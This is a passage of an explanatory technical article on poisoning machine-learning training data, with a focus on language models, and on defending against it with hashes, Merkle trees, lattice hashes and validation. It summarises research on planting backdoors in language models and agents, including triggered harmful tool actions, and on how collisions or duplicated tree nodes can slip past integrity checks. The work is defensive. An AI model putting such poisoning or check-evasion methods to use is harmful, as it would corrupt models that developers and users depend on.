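# Defending training data against poisoning: cryptographic integrity checks, access control and data validation

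## How poisoned examples get into a training run

Data poisoning is the deliberate placing of harmful examples in a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model misbehaves in a way the attacker wants. A training program shapes the model's behaviour by feeding it examples in batches and, after each batch, slightly adjusting its parameters (the numbers inside the model) so that its outputs fit the examples better. Anyone who can change the examples can therefore change the behaviour. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are especially exposed because their first and longest phase of training, called pretraining, uses text that developers gather from the public web, where anyone can publish.

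Cryptographic checks give evidence that a dataset is unchanged and comes from a known party, access control limits who may write to it, and data validation tests its content. Each control stops only some attackers, depending on where in the pipeline they act.

### From web page to model

A poisoned example can start as a reader's comment under a blog post about bicycle repair, falsely praising a brand of chain oil. A crawler, a program that downloads web pages in bulk, copies the page, and other software strips out the menus and keeps the text. Filters discard pages that are too short or in the wrong language, and a classifier gives the rest a topic and a quality score. These are about as close as pretraining text comes to having labels. In other kinds of training, people do the labelling by naming what is in a photograph or by writing or ranking model answers. The curator, the party that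 collects the dataset, stores the surviving text and often publishes it for other teams. Before training, engineers remove duplicates, sometimes have another model rewrite the text, and cut it into tokens, the word fragments a language model reads. A loader then mixes the documents into batches for training.

An attacker who publishes text online and waits for a crawler to collect it needs no privileged access. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often this would work for comments on web pages. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that supplies most open pretraining datasets, and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. They then replaced the existing comments with planted text in saved copies of the pages, without posting anything on live sites. Text extraction kept 71.9% of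 the planted comments, and 5.5% of those pages passed the filters of one open pipeline. Together, these rates imply that planted comments would get through on about 0.13% of all pages scanned (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055). The 3.4% may overstate how many pages an attacker could post on, since a saved page does not show every defence a site has against bots. Advertisements did not work for planting text, because the text the crawler keeps does not include them.

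*Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes an openly run poisoning project that asks website owners to hide links to faulty code in their pages for AI crawlers to collect. It is unclear how many sites will join and whether AI companies can filter the material out.

Other attackers take over a source that a dataset relies on, for instance by buying a lapsed web address that the dataset's index still lists. Others target the datasets and ready-trained models that teams download from hubs, which are public sites that accept uploads from almost anyone. An attacker can upload a poisoned dataset to a hub, replace a file in someone else's account or alter a file in transit. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), in *Trained to betray*, warn that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's parameters) can cause a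 coding agent to run malicious code.

The remaining attackers have some access to the organisation's systems. An employee, or an intruder with a stolen password, can write to internal storage. Either can also leave the data files alone and change the script that transforms them, or the list the loader reads. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with American, Australian, British and New Zealand partners, recommends that organisations guard data against insiders and network intruders from the moment they take it in. A contributor with a legitimate account, such as a contractor who writes training examples or a user whose feedback is used in the next round of training, can submit poisoned examples without breaking any access rule. The guidance recommends the same security standards for user feedback as for any other training data.

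### What the attacker wants

Suppose a model names birds in photographs. An attacker who wants to cause general damage swaps labels at random, such as labelling a sparrow as a finch, until the model is bad at identifying birds. An attacker who wants a single targeted error makes the model label one particular photograph of a robin as "penguin" while everything else works normally. A backdoor is behaviour learned from poisoned examples that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose. For example, the model might label any bird as a penguin if the picture includes a small yellow sticker. Papers use different names for these attacks, and *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out the US standards agency's taxonomy and terminology for them.

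The crude way to plant the sticker backdoor is to put stickers on photographs of robins and label them "penguin", but a human reviewer would notice the wrong labels. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker adds the yellow sticker to real photographs of penguins and labels them "penguin". Every label is correct, but the model may still learn that the sticker means penguin. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) got language models to learn a behaviour that appears nowhere in the training data, so a reviewer who searched the data for that behaviour would not find it.

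Poisoning that damages a model's general performance tends to be noticeable. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) compared label flipping and backdoor attacks on two standard sets of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing. Flipping labels visibly lowered accuracy. Backdoors succeeded in at least 96.67% of attempts under every condition, but they lowered ordinary accuracy by at most 3.3 percentage points, with a fifth of the data poisoned. On the digits, the change stayed within 1.15 points. A team that tests only ordinary accuracy could easily mistake a change that small for noise.

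The two aims also differ in how much poison they need. For general damage the share of bad data matters. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained matched pairs of language models, one on clean text and one with a fraction ε of corrupted tokens, and compared their perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The relative increase Δ roughly followed a power law,

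Δ ≈ C·ε^a,

where C and a shift with model size and training time. If training responded smoothly to the poison, a would be 2. A clean model sits at the bottom of a valley of error, where the ground is level, so a push of size ε raises the error only by something like ε². The measured exponents were not whole numbers. Halder and colleagues explain this by heavy-tailed data, in which rare examples carry much of the signal, though for real language models the explanation is still a hypothesis. Whatever the exact exponent, the damage shrinks towards nothing as ε does, so Poison Fountain's faulty code would have to make up a noticeable part of a corpus to do much general harm.

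### How many documents a backdoor takes

Earlier studies of pretraining poisoning assumed the attacker controlled a percentage of the data, 0.1% in one well-known case. For a large model, that percentage is a very large number of documents, so larger models looked safer. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, instead assumed the attacker controlled a fixed number of documents.

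Researchers trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. With three random seeds for each combination, they trained 72 models in total. Each poisoned document opened with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random gibberish. The documents were meant to teach the models a low-stakes behaviour, which was to write gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

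The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and at none with 100. With 250, the perplexity of the text the models generated after the trigger rose by more than 200, where a rise of 50 already means visibly degraded text. Those documents held about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it. The number of documents needed is near-constant rather than constant, because in the plots that Anthropic published, the smallest model picked up the behaviour later and more weakly than the others at 250 documents, and the curves closely match only at 500.

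The pattern held for a different behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger, in a 6.9-billion-parameter model with poison rates from 0.1% to 5%. It also held in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, learned the language switch with over 80% success from somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000 or 100,000 examples in total.

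Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors, but at very different speeds. More pretraining on clean text weakened the language-switch backdoor slowly. In a fine-tuning experiment where all the poisoned examples came first, enough clean examples afterwards brought the attack's success rate close to zero. About 100 examples of German questions with English answers cut the success rate of the GPT-3.5-turbo backdoor to below 30%. That last result overstates what a real defender could achieve, because those examples train against the exact behaviour the attacker planted, which a defender will rarely know.

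Anthropic also points out that the number of poisoned documents is not the attacker's main obstacle. The harder part is getting a poisoned page into the corpus at all, since an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could simply make it longer. Graf and colleagues divide 250 documents by their inclusion rate and estimate that an attacker would need to comment on roughly 190,000 pages. Automated posting could reach that number, but the estimate is rough because their planted comments averaged 37.5 words, while the documents in the 250-document experiment averaged 1,680 tokens.

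In later work on fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, but the number needed varied widely. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 attempts to plant a hidden action in a 4-billion-parameter agent, a model that acts by calling software tools. No attempt succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), which trained small add-on modules instead of whole models, tested a 7-billion-parameter model with only 3 to 50 poisoned examples. That model needed fewer than a 1.5-billion-parameter one did.

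In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned only the pretraining data and tested whether an agent would still take a harmful action after the clean training that follows. The backdoor survived when 0.1% of the corpus, about half a million documents, was poisoned. With the stronger of two poison designs, the 4-billion-parameter agent took the action at least once in 32 tries on 10.5% or 92.7% of test prompts, depending on the kind of trigger. Its scores on ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoor. But 250 poisoned documents had no effect at any of the three model sizes (0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters), and with 2,500 the finished agent took the action on at most 1.7% of test prompts.

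The 250-document figure applies to making a model output gibberish, and probably to other behaviours about as simple. It is not known whether a constant number of documents is also enough for harder behaviours. For one type of trigger, Hu and colleagues found that the same 50,000 poisoned documents produced final success rates of 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% as the model and its corpus grew. Each rate comes from a single run, and together they don't fit a rule based on either the number of poisoned documents or their share of the corpus.

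The 2026 results also differ on how model size affects the persistence of poisoning. Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept more of the backdoor after clean training. Graf and colleagues, who planted a preference for one company over its competitor, found the reverse. Their 65-million-parameter models kept about 40% of the effect after clean fine-tuning, while those with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept under 15%. One plausible reason is that a general preference comes up in ordinary conversation, where later training can dilute it, while a triggered action rarely does. Neither group tested this explanation. None of these pretraining experiments used a model larger than 13 billion parameters, and frontier models are far larger.

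### Three questions about a dataset

When a team says it has "verified" its training data, it may have answered any of three questions.

A cryptographic hash function computes a short digest of a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the digest. If the data's current digest matches the recorded one, the data has dataset integrity, meaning it is bit-for-bit identical to what it was when the digest was recorded.

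A digital signature establishes the authenticity of data by tying its digest to the holder of a secret key. Access control matters too, because a signature or an upload record is weak evidence of who vouched for the data if anyone could have used the account behind it.

Only data validation checks whether data is safe to learn from. It examines the content using rules, statistics or other models, but it can never confirm with certainty that the data is safe.

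NSA's guidance recommends three separate measures: hashes to detect alteration in storage and transit, signatures on the original data and each revision, and a check for malicious or inaccurate material before ingestion. It also warns that signed provenance metadata (a record of where content came from and who edited it) is not enough to establish whether the content is true.

The chain-oil comment shows why the separation matters. Once the curator has crawled the page, recorded a digest and signed it, the poisoned comment will pass every later check of integrity and authenticity. These results are correct, because the data matches the recorded digest and the curator did vouch for it.

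| Attacker's position | Same data as recorded? | Who vouched for it? | Control that can catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes text before the crawl | Yes | The curator, unknowingly | Data validation |
| Takes over a source after the curator indexed it | No | The curator, for the old content only | Digests in the index |
| Alters a file on a hub or in transit | No | Nobody, for the altered file | Digest or signature check |
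| Uploads a poisoned dataset to a hub | Yes | The attacker | A rule about whose data to accept; data validation |
| Writes to internal storage | No, if the digest is older than the change and out of the attacker's reach | Nobody, unless the attacker has a signing key | Access control; digest check |
| Contributes through a legitimate account | Yes | The contributor | Data validation |

NSA's guidance also advises organisations to consider asking their suppliers for a formal certificate that data and models are free from *known* compromised data. Such a certificate identifies who vouched for the data and models, but leaves the supplier to judge whether they are safe. The supplier may know the sources better but has the same imperfect tests.

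## Fixing the contents of a dataset with hashes and Merkle trees

A digest reliably identifies training data only if nobody can change the data without changing the digest. How hard it is to make such a change undetected by the digest depends on the hash function, what the team feeds into it, and whether the attacker influenced the data before anyone hashed it.

### Collisions and second preimages

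SHA-256, a common hash function for datasets, returns a 32-byte (256-bit) digest whether the input is one word or a terabyte of text. There are far more possible inputs than digests, so some inputs must share a digest, and the function's security depends on how hard it is to find them.

An attacker can look for two inputs with the same digest in two main ways, both defined in *Elliptic Curve Multiset Hash* (Maitin-Shepard, Tibouchi and Aranha, 2016). In a second-preimage attack, the attacker starts from a known input and looks for a different one with the same digest. In a collision attack, the attacker may choose both inputs. Collisions are much easier to find because the attacker can compare every candidate with every other candidate. For a good hash function with n-bit digests, a second preimage takes about 2^n attempts and a collision about 2^(n/2). With SHA-256, that means about 2^256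 and 2^128 attempts, both far out of reach. With a 128-bit digest, a collision would take only about 2^64 attempts, which a well-funded attacker could manage.

Second-preimage resistance is enough for a dataset that the attacker had no part in making. When the attacker supplies some of the data, the curator needs collision resistance. Otherwise the attacker can prepare a harmless file and a poisoned file with the same digest, submit the harmless one, and replace it with the poisoned one after the curator has reviewed it and recorded its digest. Anyone who trains on text or files from strangers should assume that an attacker supplied some of them.

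Nobody has proved that SHA-256 is collision resistant, but cryptographers trust it because years of attempts to break it have failed. In December 2026, *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported a warning from US agencies that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, and the public statements do not name the algorithms. The warning does not justify dropping SHA-256, but it is a reason to record which hash function produced each digest, so that a team can rehash its data with another one if necessary.

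### Making and checking a manifest

A manifest is a list of a dataset's files or records with the digest of each. To make one, a program reads every file in full, writes down its path, size and digest, and then hashes the manifest itself. Engineers sign this final digest or store it where people with write access to the dataset cannot reach it, since an attacker who can rewrite both the files and the manifest would otherwise pass every check.

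To check the dataset, a program first compares the manifest's digest with the stored one, then rehashes the files and reports any whose hashes don't match the manifest. It should also report missing and extra files. If it checks only the listed files, it will miss a poisoned file that someone has added to the folder, and a loader that reads the whole folder will include that file in the training data.

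The manifest protects only the data included in the hash, and labels are easy to leave out because they are often stored in a separate table. Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, trained a small network to recognise vehicles from about 9,600 sound recordings made at road junctions in Melbourne. Changing 48 labels, 0.5% of the dataset, from "truck" to "car" did not alter the recordings, so a manifest of the sound files alone would still have matched. Over three training runs, the poisoned model classified 95.7% of the test trucks as cars on average, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

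These numbers are better evidence of the limits of overall accuracy than of the power of 48 flipped labels. The training data contained only about 182 trucks, so the attack relabelled roughly a quarter of them. Cars made up 84.4% of the recordings, so a model that always answered "car" would score only about three points below the clean one. If the clean model had recognised most trucks, losing nearly all of them should have lowered accuracy by about 2.6 points. Accuracy didn't drop, which suggests that the clean model was already poor at recognising trucks. Dahme is still right in general that if a class makes up a fraction β of the test data, getting every example of it wrong lowers overall accuracy by at most β.

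Metadata needs the same protection. If the loader samples pages by quality score, an attacker can make poisoned pages appear more often in training by raising their scores, without changing the text. Dahme also lists the files that split records between training and testing among the places most exposed to label flipping.

The order of training examples can matter too. In the fine-tuning experiment described earlier, clean examples that came after the poisoned ones nearly erased the backdoor, so an attacker might benefit just from moving the poisoned examples to the end. A manifest sorted by file name does not record the order of the data during training. To record it, the team also has to hash the loader's list and the random seed that determines the shuffle.

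Differences in format cause the opposite problem, a mismatch when nothing important has changed. A hash function works on bytes, so saving the same table with different line endings or compression changes the digest. Staff who see many harmless mismatches may start to ignore them. The usual remedy is to agree on an exact format for the data before hashing it. For example, in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing*, Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026) design tamper-evident records for data markets. Before hashing a model's parameters, they write the fields in a fixed order and round the numbers to eight decimal places.

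The written form must also mark where one field ends and the next begins. If a program joins the record number and label directly, record 1 with label 12 and record 11 with label 2 both become "112", so they get the same digest even if the hash function has no weakness. Separators or fixed field lengths prevent this. So does TupleHash, a function for hashing lists of fields, covered by NIST's *SHA-3 Derived Functions* (2026), a draft revision of a US standard.

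### Building a Merkle tree

For a billion records, the digests alone take up 32 gigabytes. Anyone checking a single record against this manifest needs the whole list, because only the whole list produces the digest that the curator stored. A Merkle tree removes this need by combining the digests in pairs until only one, the Merkle root, remains.

Take eight photographs of birds, each with a label. The program hashes every record into a leaf, L1 to L8, then hashes neighbouring leaves together, then the results of that, and so on:

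```
                        root*
                 /                \
           N1234                    N5678*
          /     \                  /      \
       N12       N34           N56*        N78
      /   \     /   \         /    \      /   \
    L1    L2  L3    L4      L5    L6*   L7    L8
```

If someone changes the label of photograph 6 from "robin" to "penguin", L6 changes because the label is part of its input. N56 then changes because L6 is part of its input, and so do N5678 and the root. The asterisks mark these four digests. The other eleven stay the same. A verifier who kept only the old 32-byte root will detect the change unless the attacker finds a collision somewhere along the path.

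Dahme proposes this defence for the vehicle recordings, with the leaf for record i defined as

ℓ_i = SHA-256(id_i ‖ y_i ‖ h_i^wav ‖ h_i^feat),

where ‖ means joining strings end to end, id is the record's identifier, y its label, and the two h terms are digests of the sound file and of the spectrogram, the picture of the sound that the network actually learns from. The training program computes the root before it loads any data and stops if the root differs from the recorded one. With this leaf, any of the 48 flips would have stopped the run.

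The tree also lets a curator prove, with little data and computation, that one record belongs to a dataset. To prove that photograph 6 is included, the curator supplies L5, N78 and N1234. The verifier hashes the photograph and its label to get L6, combines it with L5 to get N56, combines that with N78, combines the result with N1234, and compares the final digest with the root. This inclusion proof needs one digest per level of the tree. A billion records fit in a tree of 30 levels, since 2^30 is slightly more than a billion, so the proof is 30 digests of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes.

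A Merkle tree can lose these guarantees if leaves and inner nodes are hashed in the same way, because an attacker can then present the 64 bytes that make up an inner node as a record. Adding a different prefix to each kind of input before hashing prevents this.

Duplicating nodes to handle an odd number of records can give two different datasets the same root. In the tree that Xu and colleagues describe, a leaf is the hash of a document without its position, and the program duplicates the last node of any level that has an odd number of nodes. With seven documents, the program pairs the seventh leaf with itself, so adding a second copy of document 7 doesn't change the root. Larger trees can allow more copies. For example, 1,025 documents have the same root as 2,048 documents of which the last 1,024 are copies of number 1,025. An attacker whose document comes last could therefore make it half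 of the dataset without changing the root. Including each record's position in its leaf, or storing the number of records next to the root, prevents this.

### Locating a change

A mismatched root shows that something changed. To find out what, a verifier compares the tree with that of an authentic copy, following the differing digests down from the root. Trees usually have one leaf per line or block of the file, so this identifies the line or block that changed. In *Structure-Aware Merkle Trees for Tamper-Localizable Dataset and Model Integrity*, Ali and Cassioli (2026) instead build a separate tree for every column of a table, with one leaf per cell. Each leaf includes the column name and row number, so the value 42 in row 3 of the column "amount" is hashed as "col:amount:3:42". The program then hashes each column's root with the column's name and combines the results into one root, which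 the owner publishes on a blockchain.

This is mainly useful after an incident. If a team has already trained a model on a tampered copy, downloading the correct file helps only with the next model. Learning that the attacker flipped two labels, rather than thousands, helps the team decide what to do about the deployed model.

In Ali and Cassioli's tests, the method found the exact cell every time, as expected, since each cell has its own leaf. Building the tree took 4.1 times as long as building a line-by-line tree for a table with 3 columns, and 29.7 times as long for one with 30. The test files were all under 2 megabytes. A table of 800 rows and 10 columns took about one second, and build time grew in proportion to the number of rows. At that rate, a billion cells would take about a day and a half, although faster code than this browser prototype would surely reduce that. Inserting one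 row in a 20-row table caused the verifier to flag nearly all the rows after it, because every later row number had shifted.

The verifier must still get an authentic copy from somewhere, and can use the root to recognise it. Ali and Cassioli acknowledge that a signed list with one digest per column would locate single changes just as well, and that the tree's single short root is a modest advantage at the sizes they tested.

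### Why spot checks miss small poison

Inclusion proofs make it tempting to check a large dataset by sampling. An auditor who trusts the root picks records at random, asks for each one with its proof, and rejects the dataset if any proof fails. If an attacker altered m of N records, one random pick misses all of them with probability 1 − m/N. The chance that k picks find at least one is therefore about

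1 − (1 − m/N)^k.

In the pretraining experiments, 250 documents were enough for a simple backdoor. If an attacker altered that many records in a dataset of a billion, a million random checks would have only a 22% chance of finding at least one of them. Reaching 95% would take about 12 million checks, which is feasible, but the number depends on how many records the attacker altered. If the attacker altered only one, the auditor would have to check 950 million different records for the same confidence.

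Another weakness of sampling is that an attacker who controls the storage can return the original records to the auditor and the altered ones to the training program. Checks are most useful on the bytes that the model is about to learn from, which the training program has to read anyway. Hashing all of those bytes as they load avoids both weaknesses, provided that it does not slow training too much.

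### Hashing records as they load

*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) presents a system that hashes training data on GPUs, the processors that do most of the computation in training. A GPU can hash many records at once. It can also receive data directly from storage, bypassing the computer's main processor (the CPU), where existing signing tools do their hashing.

A Merkle tree is awkward here because the loader delivers records in random order, while each leaf has a fixed place in the tree. The program would have to hold leaves until their neighbours arrived. Sentry instead uses a lattice hash, which turns each record into a list of numbers, its digest, and adds the digests position by position. Each sum wraps round to zero at a fixed limit. For example, if digests were three digits long and only the last digit of each sum were kept, (7, 2, 9) and (5, 9, 4) would add up to (2, 1, 3) in either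 order. The real version uses 16-bit numbers, which wrap round at 65,536.

Because the total is a plain sum, it is also easy to update. Facebook's *Open-sourcing homomorphic hashing to secure update propagation* (2019) introduced the company's version, LtHash, for keeping copies of a database consistent. When row 2 of a table changes from "orange" to "peach", the program subtracts the old row's hash and adds the new one's, without using the rest of the table or a stored tree.

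In Sentry, each data provider publishes a signed total of the hashes of its records. Every record has a tag naming its provider, and the training program keeps one running sum per provider. For each batch, the program groups the records by provider, hashes them, adds the hashes to each provider's sum and passes the batch on to training. After the last batch, it compares each sum with that provider's signed total.

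A partial sum can't be checked against the published total, so by the time the check fails, the model has already learned from every altered record. The team then has to discard the run or go back to a copy of the model saved before it. A training run that samples only part of a dataset, or repeats some sources more than others, won't produce the published total, so it needs a total computed for exactly that selection. To catch an altered record before training on it, a team can run the whole check in advance or look up each record in a list of digests that it has already verified. With SHA-256, this list takes up 32 bytes per record.

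An attacker could also insert 65,536 copies of one poisoned record without changing the sum. Adding the same list of 16-bit numbers 65,536 times returns every number in the sum to its original value, according to the documentation of *lthash-rs 1.0.1*, a software library for LtHash. Hashing each record together with a unique number prevents this. Gan and Ghodsi add such a number to each block when they hash models. In a shuffled dataset, each number would have to stay with its record.

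Labels may also be unprotected. Gan and Ghodsi store a digest with each record's data, label and provider tag, but they describe an image's digest as the hash of its pixel values. If the hash leaves out the label, checking it would miss Dahme's 48 label flips. Hashing the label with the pixels would fix this with almost no extra computation.

The GPU version authenticated datasets up to 180 times faster than a CPU version. The whole data pipeline ran up to 27 times faster on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, and up to 10 times faster on HellaSwag, a set of sentence-completion questions. Part of the pipeline's speedup probably comes from moving the image processing to the GPU. With batches of 32 records, authentication took 41% of pipeline time on the CPU and 13% on the GPU for images, and 76% on the CPU and 5% on the GPU for text. Increasing the number of data providers from one to 128 added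 15% to the authentication time.

These datasets are tiny compared with pretraining corpora, which run to many terabytes. The CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels, about 150 megabytes, and Gan and Ghodsi used 40,000 HellaSwag records. Loading data from storage already took up to 84% of pipeline time in the tests, so at larger scale storage may slow the pipeline more than hashing does. Sentry also assumes that the providers' and users' machines are secure and that the system linking signing keys to identities works. It covers tampering on the hub, in transit and on the user's storage, up to the moment when data enters GPU memory.

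### How long a lattice digest must be

Sentry's lattice digests are 64 bytes long, or 32 numbers of 16 bits. Facebook's version produces digests 32 times longer, at 2 kilobytes or 1,024 such numbers. Gan and Ghodsi say that they follow the LtHash code published by Meta (2025), Facebook's parent company, but that code does not accept fewer than 1,000 numbers. According to its comments, the 1,024-number version has over 200 bits of security, meaning that an attack would take more than 2^200 steps.

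For an ordinary hash function, 64 bytes would be generous. A sum needs more because changes to different records can cancel out. An attacker can make many trivial variants of each of several thousand records, for instance by brightening one pixel slightly, and look for a combination that restores the original total. Wagner, in *A Generalized Birthday Problem*, found an efficient way to search for one. The algorithm pairs up the lists of variants and keeps only pairs whose sums are zero in a few chosen bits, then pairs up the survivors and clears more bits, until the whole sum is zero. With k lists and n-bit digests this takes about

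k · 2^(n/(1 + log₂ k))

steps. For a 512-bit digest and 32,768 altered records, which CIFAR-10 could supply, that comes to about 2^47. At a billion steps a second, the search would take less than two days, although it would need a great deal of memory. Most of the altered records could be harmless ones that the attacker changes only to balance the sum. An ideal 512-bit hash function would require 2^256 steps for a collision.

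Maitin-Shepard and colleagues estimate that, when the attacker is free to choose k, an additive hash with an n-bit digest gives about 2√n bits of security, which is 45 bits for Sentry's digest length and 256 for Facebook's. This estimate and Wagner's formula are both for sums of single large numbers. The same staged search should work on lists of small numbers, but the exact amount of computation may differ.

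Maitin-Shepard and colleagues also point out that for any additive hash of this kind, finding a second preimage is no harder than finding a collision. An attacker therefore gains this advantage even over a dataset they contributed nothing to.

Using Facebook's length would solve the problem. A running sum of 2 kilobytes per provider takes very little memory, but the GPU would have to produce 32 times as much hash output for each record, so speeds would differ from those measured for Sentry. The elliptic-curve hash that Maitin-Shepard and colleagues propose provides 128 bits of security with a digest of about 256 bits, and one 4 GHz processor handled over three million elements a second with it. Its security depends on a mathematical problem that a large quantum computer could solve.

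### What a matching digest establishes

Suppose that a team hashes labels, order and metadata along with the content, builds the tree carefully, and finds that the root matches. The team can then state the following:

Unless someone has found a collision, the data this program read is identical, in everything the digest covers, to the data used to compute the reference digest.

The statement also depends on having the right reference digest and a sound checking program. The claim is narrower for a lattice total, because the sum is designed to be independent of order.

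Hashes and Merkle trees cannot detect changes made before the data is first hashed. Dahme lists a compromised company that supplies the labels among the possible attackers. If that company flips the 48 labels before the pipeline computes its leaves, they will pass every later check, just as the chain-oil comment does. Dahme nevertheless calls hashes, tree commitments and signatures the only reliable defences against these attacks, which is true at most of changes made after the commitment. Ali and Cassioli more carefully limit their claims to an attacker who modifies a file after its owner has published the root.

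Hashing earlier helps to some extent. If a team hashes labels as they arrive from the people who wrote them, there are fewer systems in which someone could alter them undetected. Teams can't hash text from the web that early. But if someone later identifies a planted comment, an inclusion proof checked against the digest can show that a particular version of the dataset contained it, and the team can look for the models trained on that version.

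## Hash checks on datasets collected from the web

The curators of many of the largest image datasets publish only an index, which lists a web address and a caption for each image, and users download the images from the original sites. LAION-5B, a 2022 index, covers more than five billion captioned images, which would take up several hundred terabytes, and hosting them would raise copyright and privacy problems. In *How to deal with images that cannot be downloaded?* (vtddggg, 2023), a discussion thread for users of another index, a maintainer explains that an image deleted from its original site also disappears from the dataset, which would not happen if the maintainers published copies.

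The image at a web address can change between the curator's visit and the user's download. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) use the term "split-view poisoning" for an attack that exploits this gap. Their study is the main field evidence on what hashes can do to protect web data.

### Buying expired domains

An attacker can carry out the attack cheaply by buying a domain name that its owner has stopped paying for. They can then serve any file at the old addresses, and everyone who later downloads the dataset will receive it, so the attacker doesn't need to know when the downloads will happen. The attacker can't change the captions or add links, because those are in the index.

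Carlini and colleagues examined ten datasets, three of faces and seven of captioned images. They looked up every domain in May 2022 and again in August, each time from two data centres, and counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed. They then checked which expired domains were for sale and calculated how much of each dataset an attacker could control by spending $1,000 on the domains with the most images per dollar.

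| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% |
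| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | 0.02% |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | 0.02% |

Older datasets are generally easier to poison because more of their domains have expired, but new ones are vulnerable too. The COYO-700M figure is from the day of its release. Collecting the dataset had taken nearly a year, and some domains had expired in the meantime.

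At July 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M (about 41,000 images) or COYO-700M (about 75,000 images).

This matters only if people still download the images from their original URLs. To find out, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each dataset and logged the requests for a year, answering each image request with a "not found" error. They received about 15 million requests a month, many from ordinary web crawlers. They counted an IP address as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of that dataset's URLs on their domains, including at least one on each of the six, and if at least half of its requests to the domains were for those URLs.

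By this strict count, Conceptual Captions 3M had at least 29 downloads every month and LAION-400M had at least 10. All ten datasets together had more than 800 in six months. Most visitors requested the links in the random order of the index, so it is hard to explain the traffic as anything other than dataset downloads.

Carlini and colleagues also checked whether someone had already carried out such an attack by searching for domains that had changed owners and now served different images. They found one among the domains with more than ten images in Conceptual Captions 3M. It belonged to a speculator whose site returned an advertisement for every image. They found none in LAION-400M.

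### What 1,000 replaced images can do

Carlini and colleagues tested whether control of the images alone is enough by simulating the attack on a local copy of LAION-400M. They used that copy to train CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with captions. A CLIP model can classify a picture by choosing the closest label from a list.

The researchers picked ten labels, such as "apple", and an unrelated picture for each. For every label, they found 1,000 images that had that word in the caption and were hosted on domains that could be bought, and replaced them with the unrelated picture. For "apple", the model was trained on the same picture with 1,000 different captions about apples. They also tried to make the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that uses CLIP, flag ten harmless pictures. They used each picture to replace 1,000 images whose captions LAION's index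 marked as unsafe.

The first attack succeeded for 60% of the pictures and the second for at least 90%. Each picture made up only 0.00025% of the dataset. The success rates are rough because they come from ten pictures per goal and a single training run, but they show that an attacker can succeed without changing captions. The domains for each goal would have cost up to $1,000 in total. This attacker needs images with particular captions, while the $60 estimate is for the cheapest images, whatever their captions.

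### Checking each image against its digest

The reviewers at the security conference that accepted the study objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large-scale dataset of the previous decade lacked these checks.

In the proposed check, the curator computes the SHA-256 digest of each image when first collecting it and publishes the digest next to the link. The user's download program hashes each file it receives and discards any that doesn't match. Someone who later buys the domain would have to find a second preimage, meaning a different file with the same digest, to get past the check, and this is computationally infeasible.

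Hash checks fully protect against split-view poisoning if the index is authentic and the curator computed the digests before the attacker replaced any content. The second condition may not hold for LAION-5B. LAION (2024), the non-profit that publishes the dataset, computed its image digests in early 2023 in response to the study, but the links came from web crawls up to September 2022. If an attacker replaced an image in between, the poisoned file passes the check.

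Web images change fast enough for such a delay to matter. Carlini and colleagues used a sensitive measure of similarity and found that 183 million of the 408 million images in LAION-400M had changed between November 2021 and August 2022. They inspected a few thousand of the affected domains and found nothing malicious.

The protection also depends on the hash function. LAION describes its digests as MD5, an older 128-bit function, whereas Carlini and colleagues report that LAION published SHA-256 digests. An MD5 check would still stop someone who bought a domain after the hashing, because nobody has a practical second-preimage attack on MD5. But MD5 collisions are easy to produce, so the check would not stop a site's owner who had prepared a colliding pair of images before the hashing.

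### The cost in lost images

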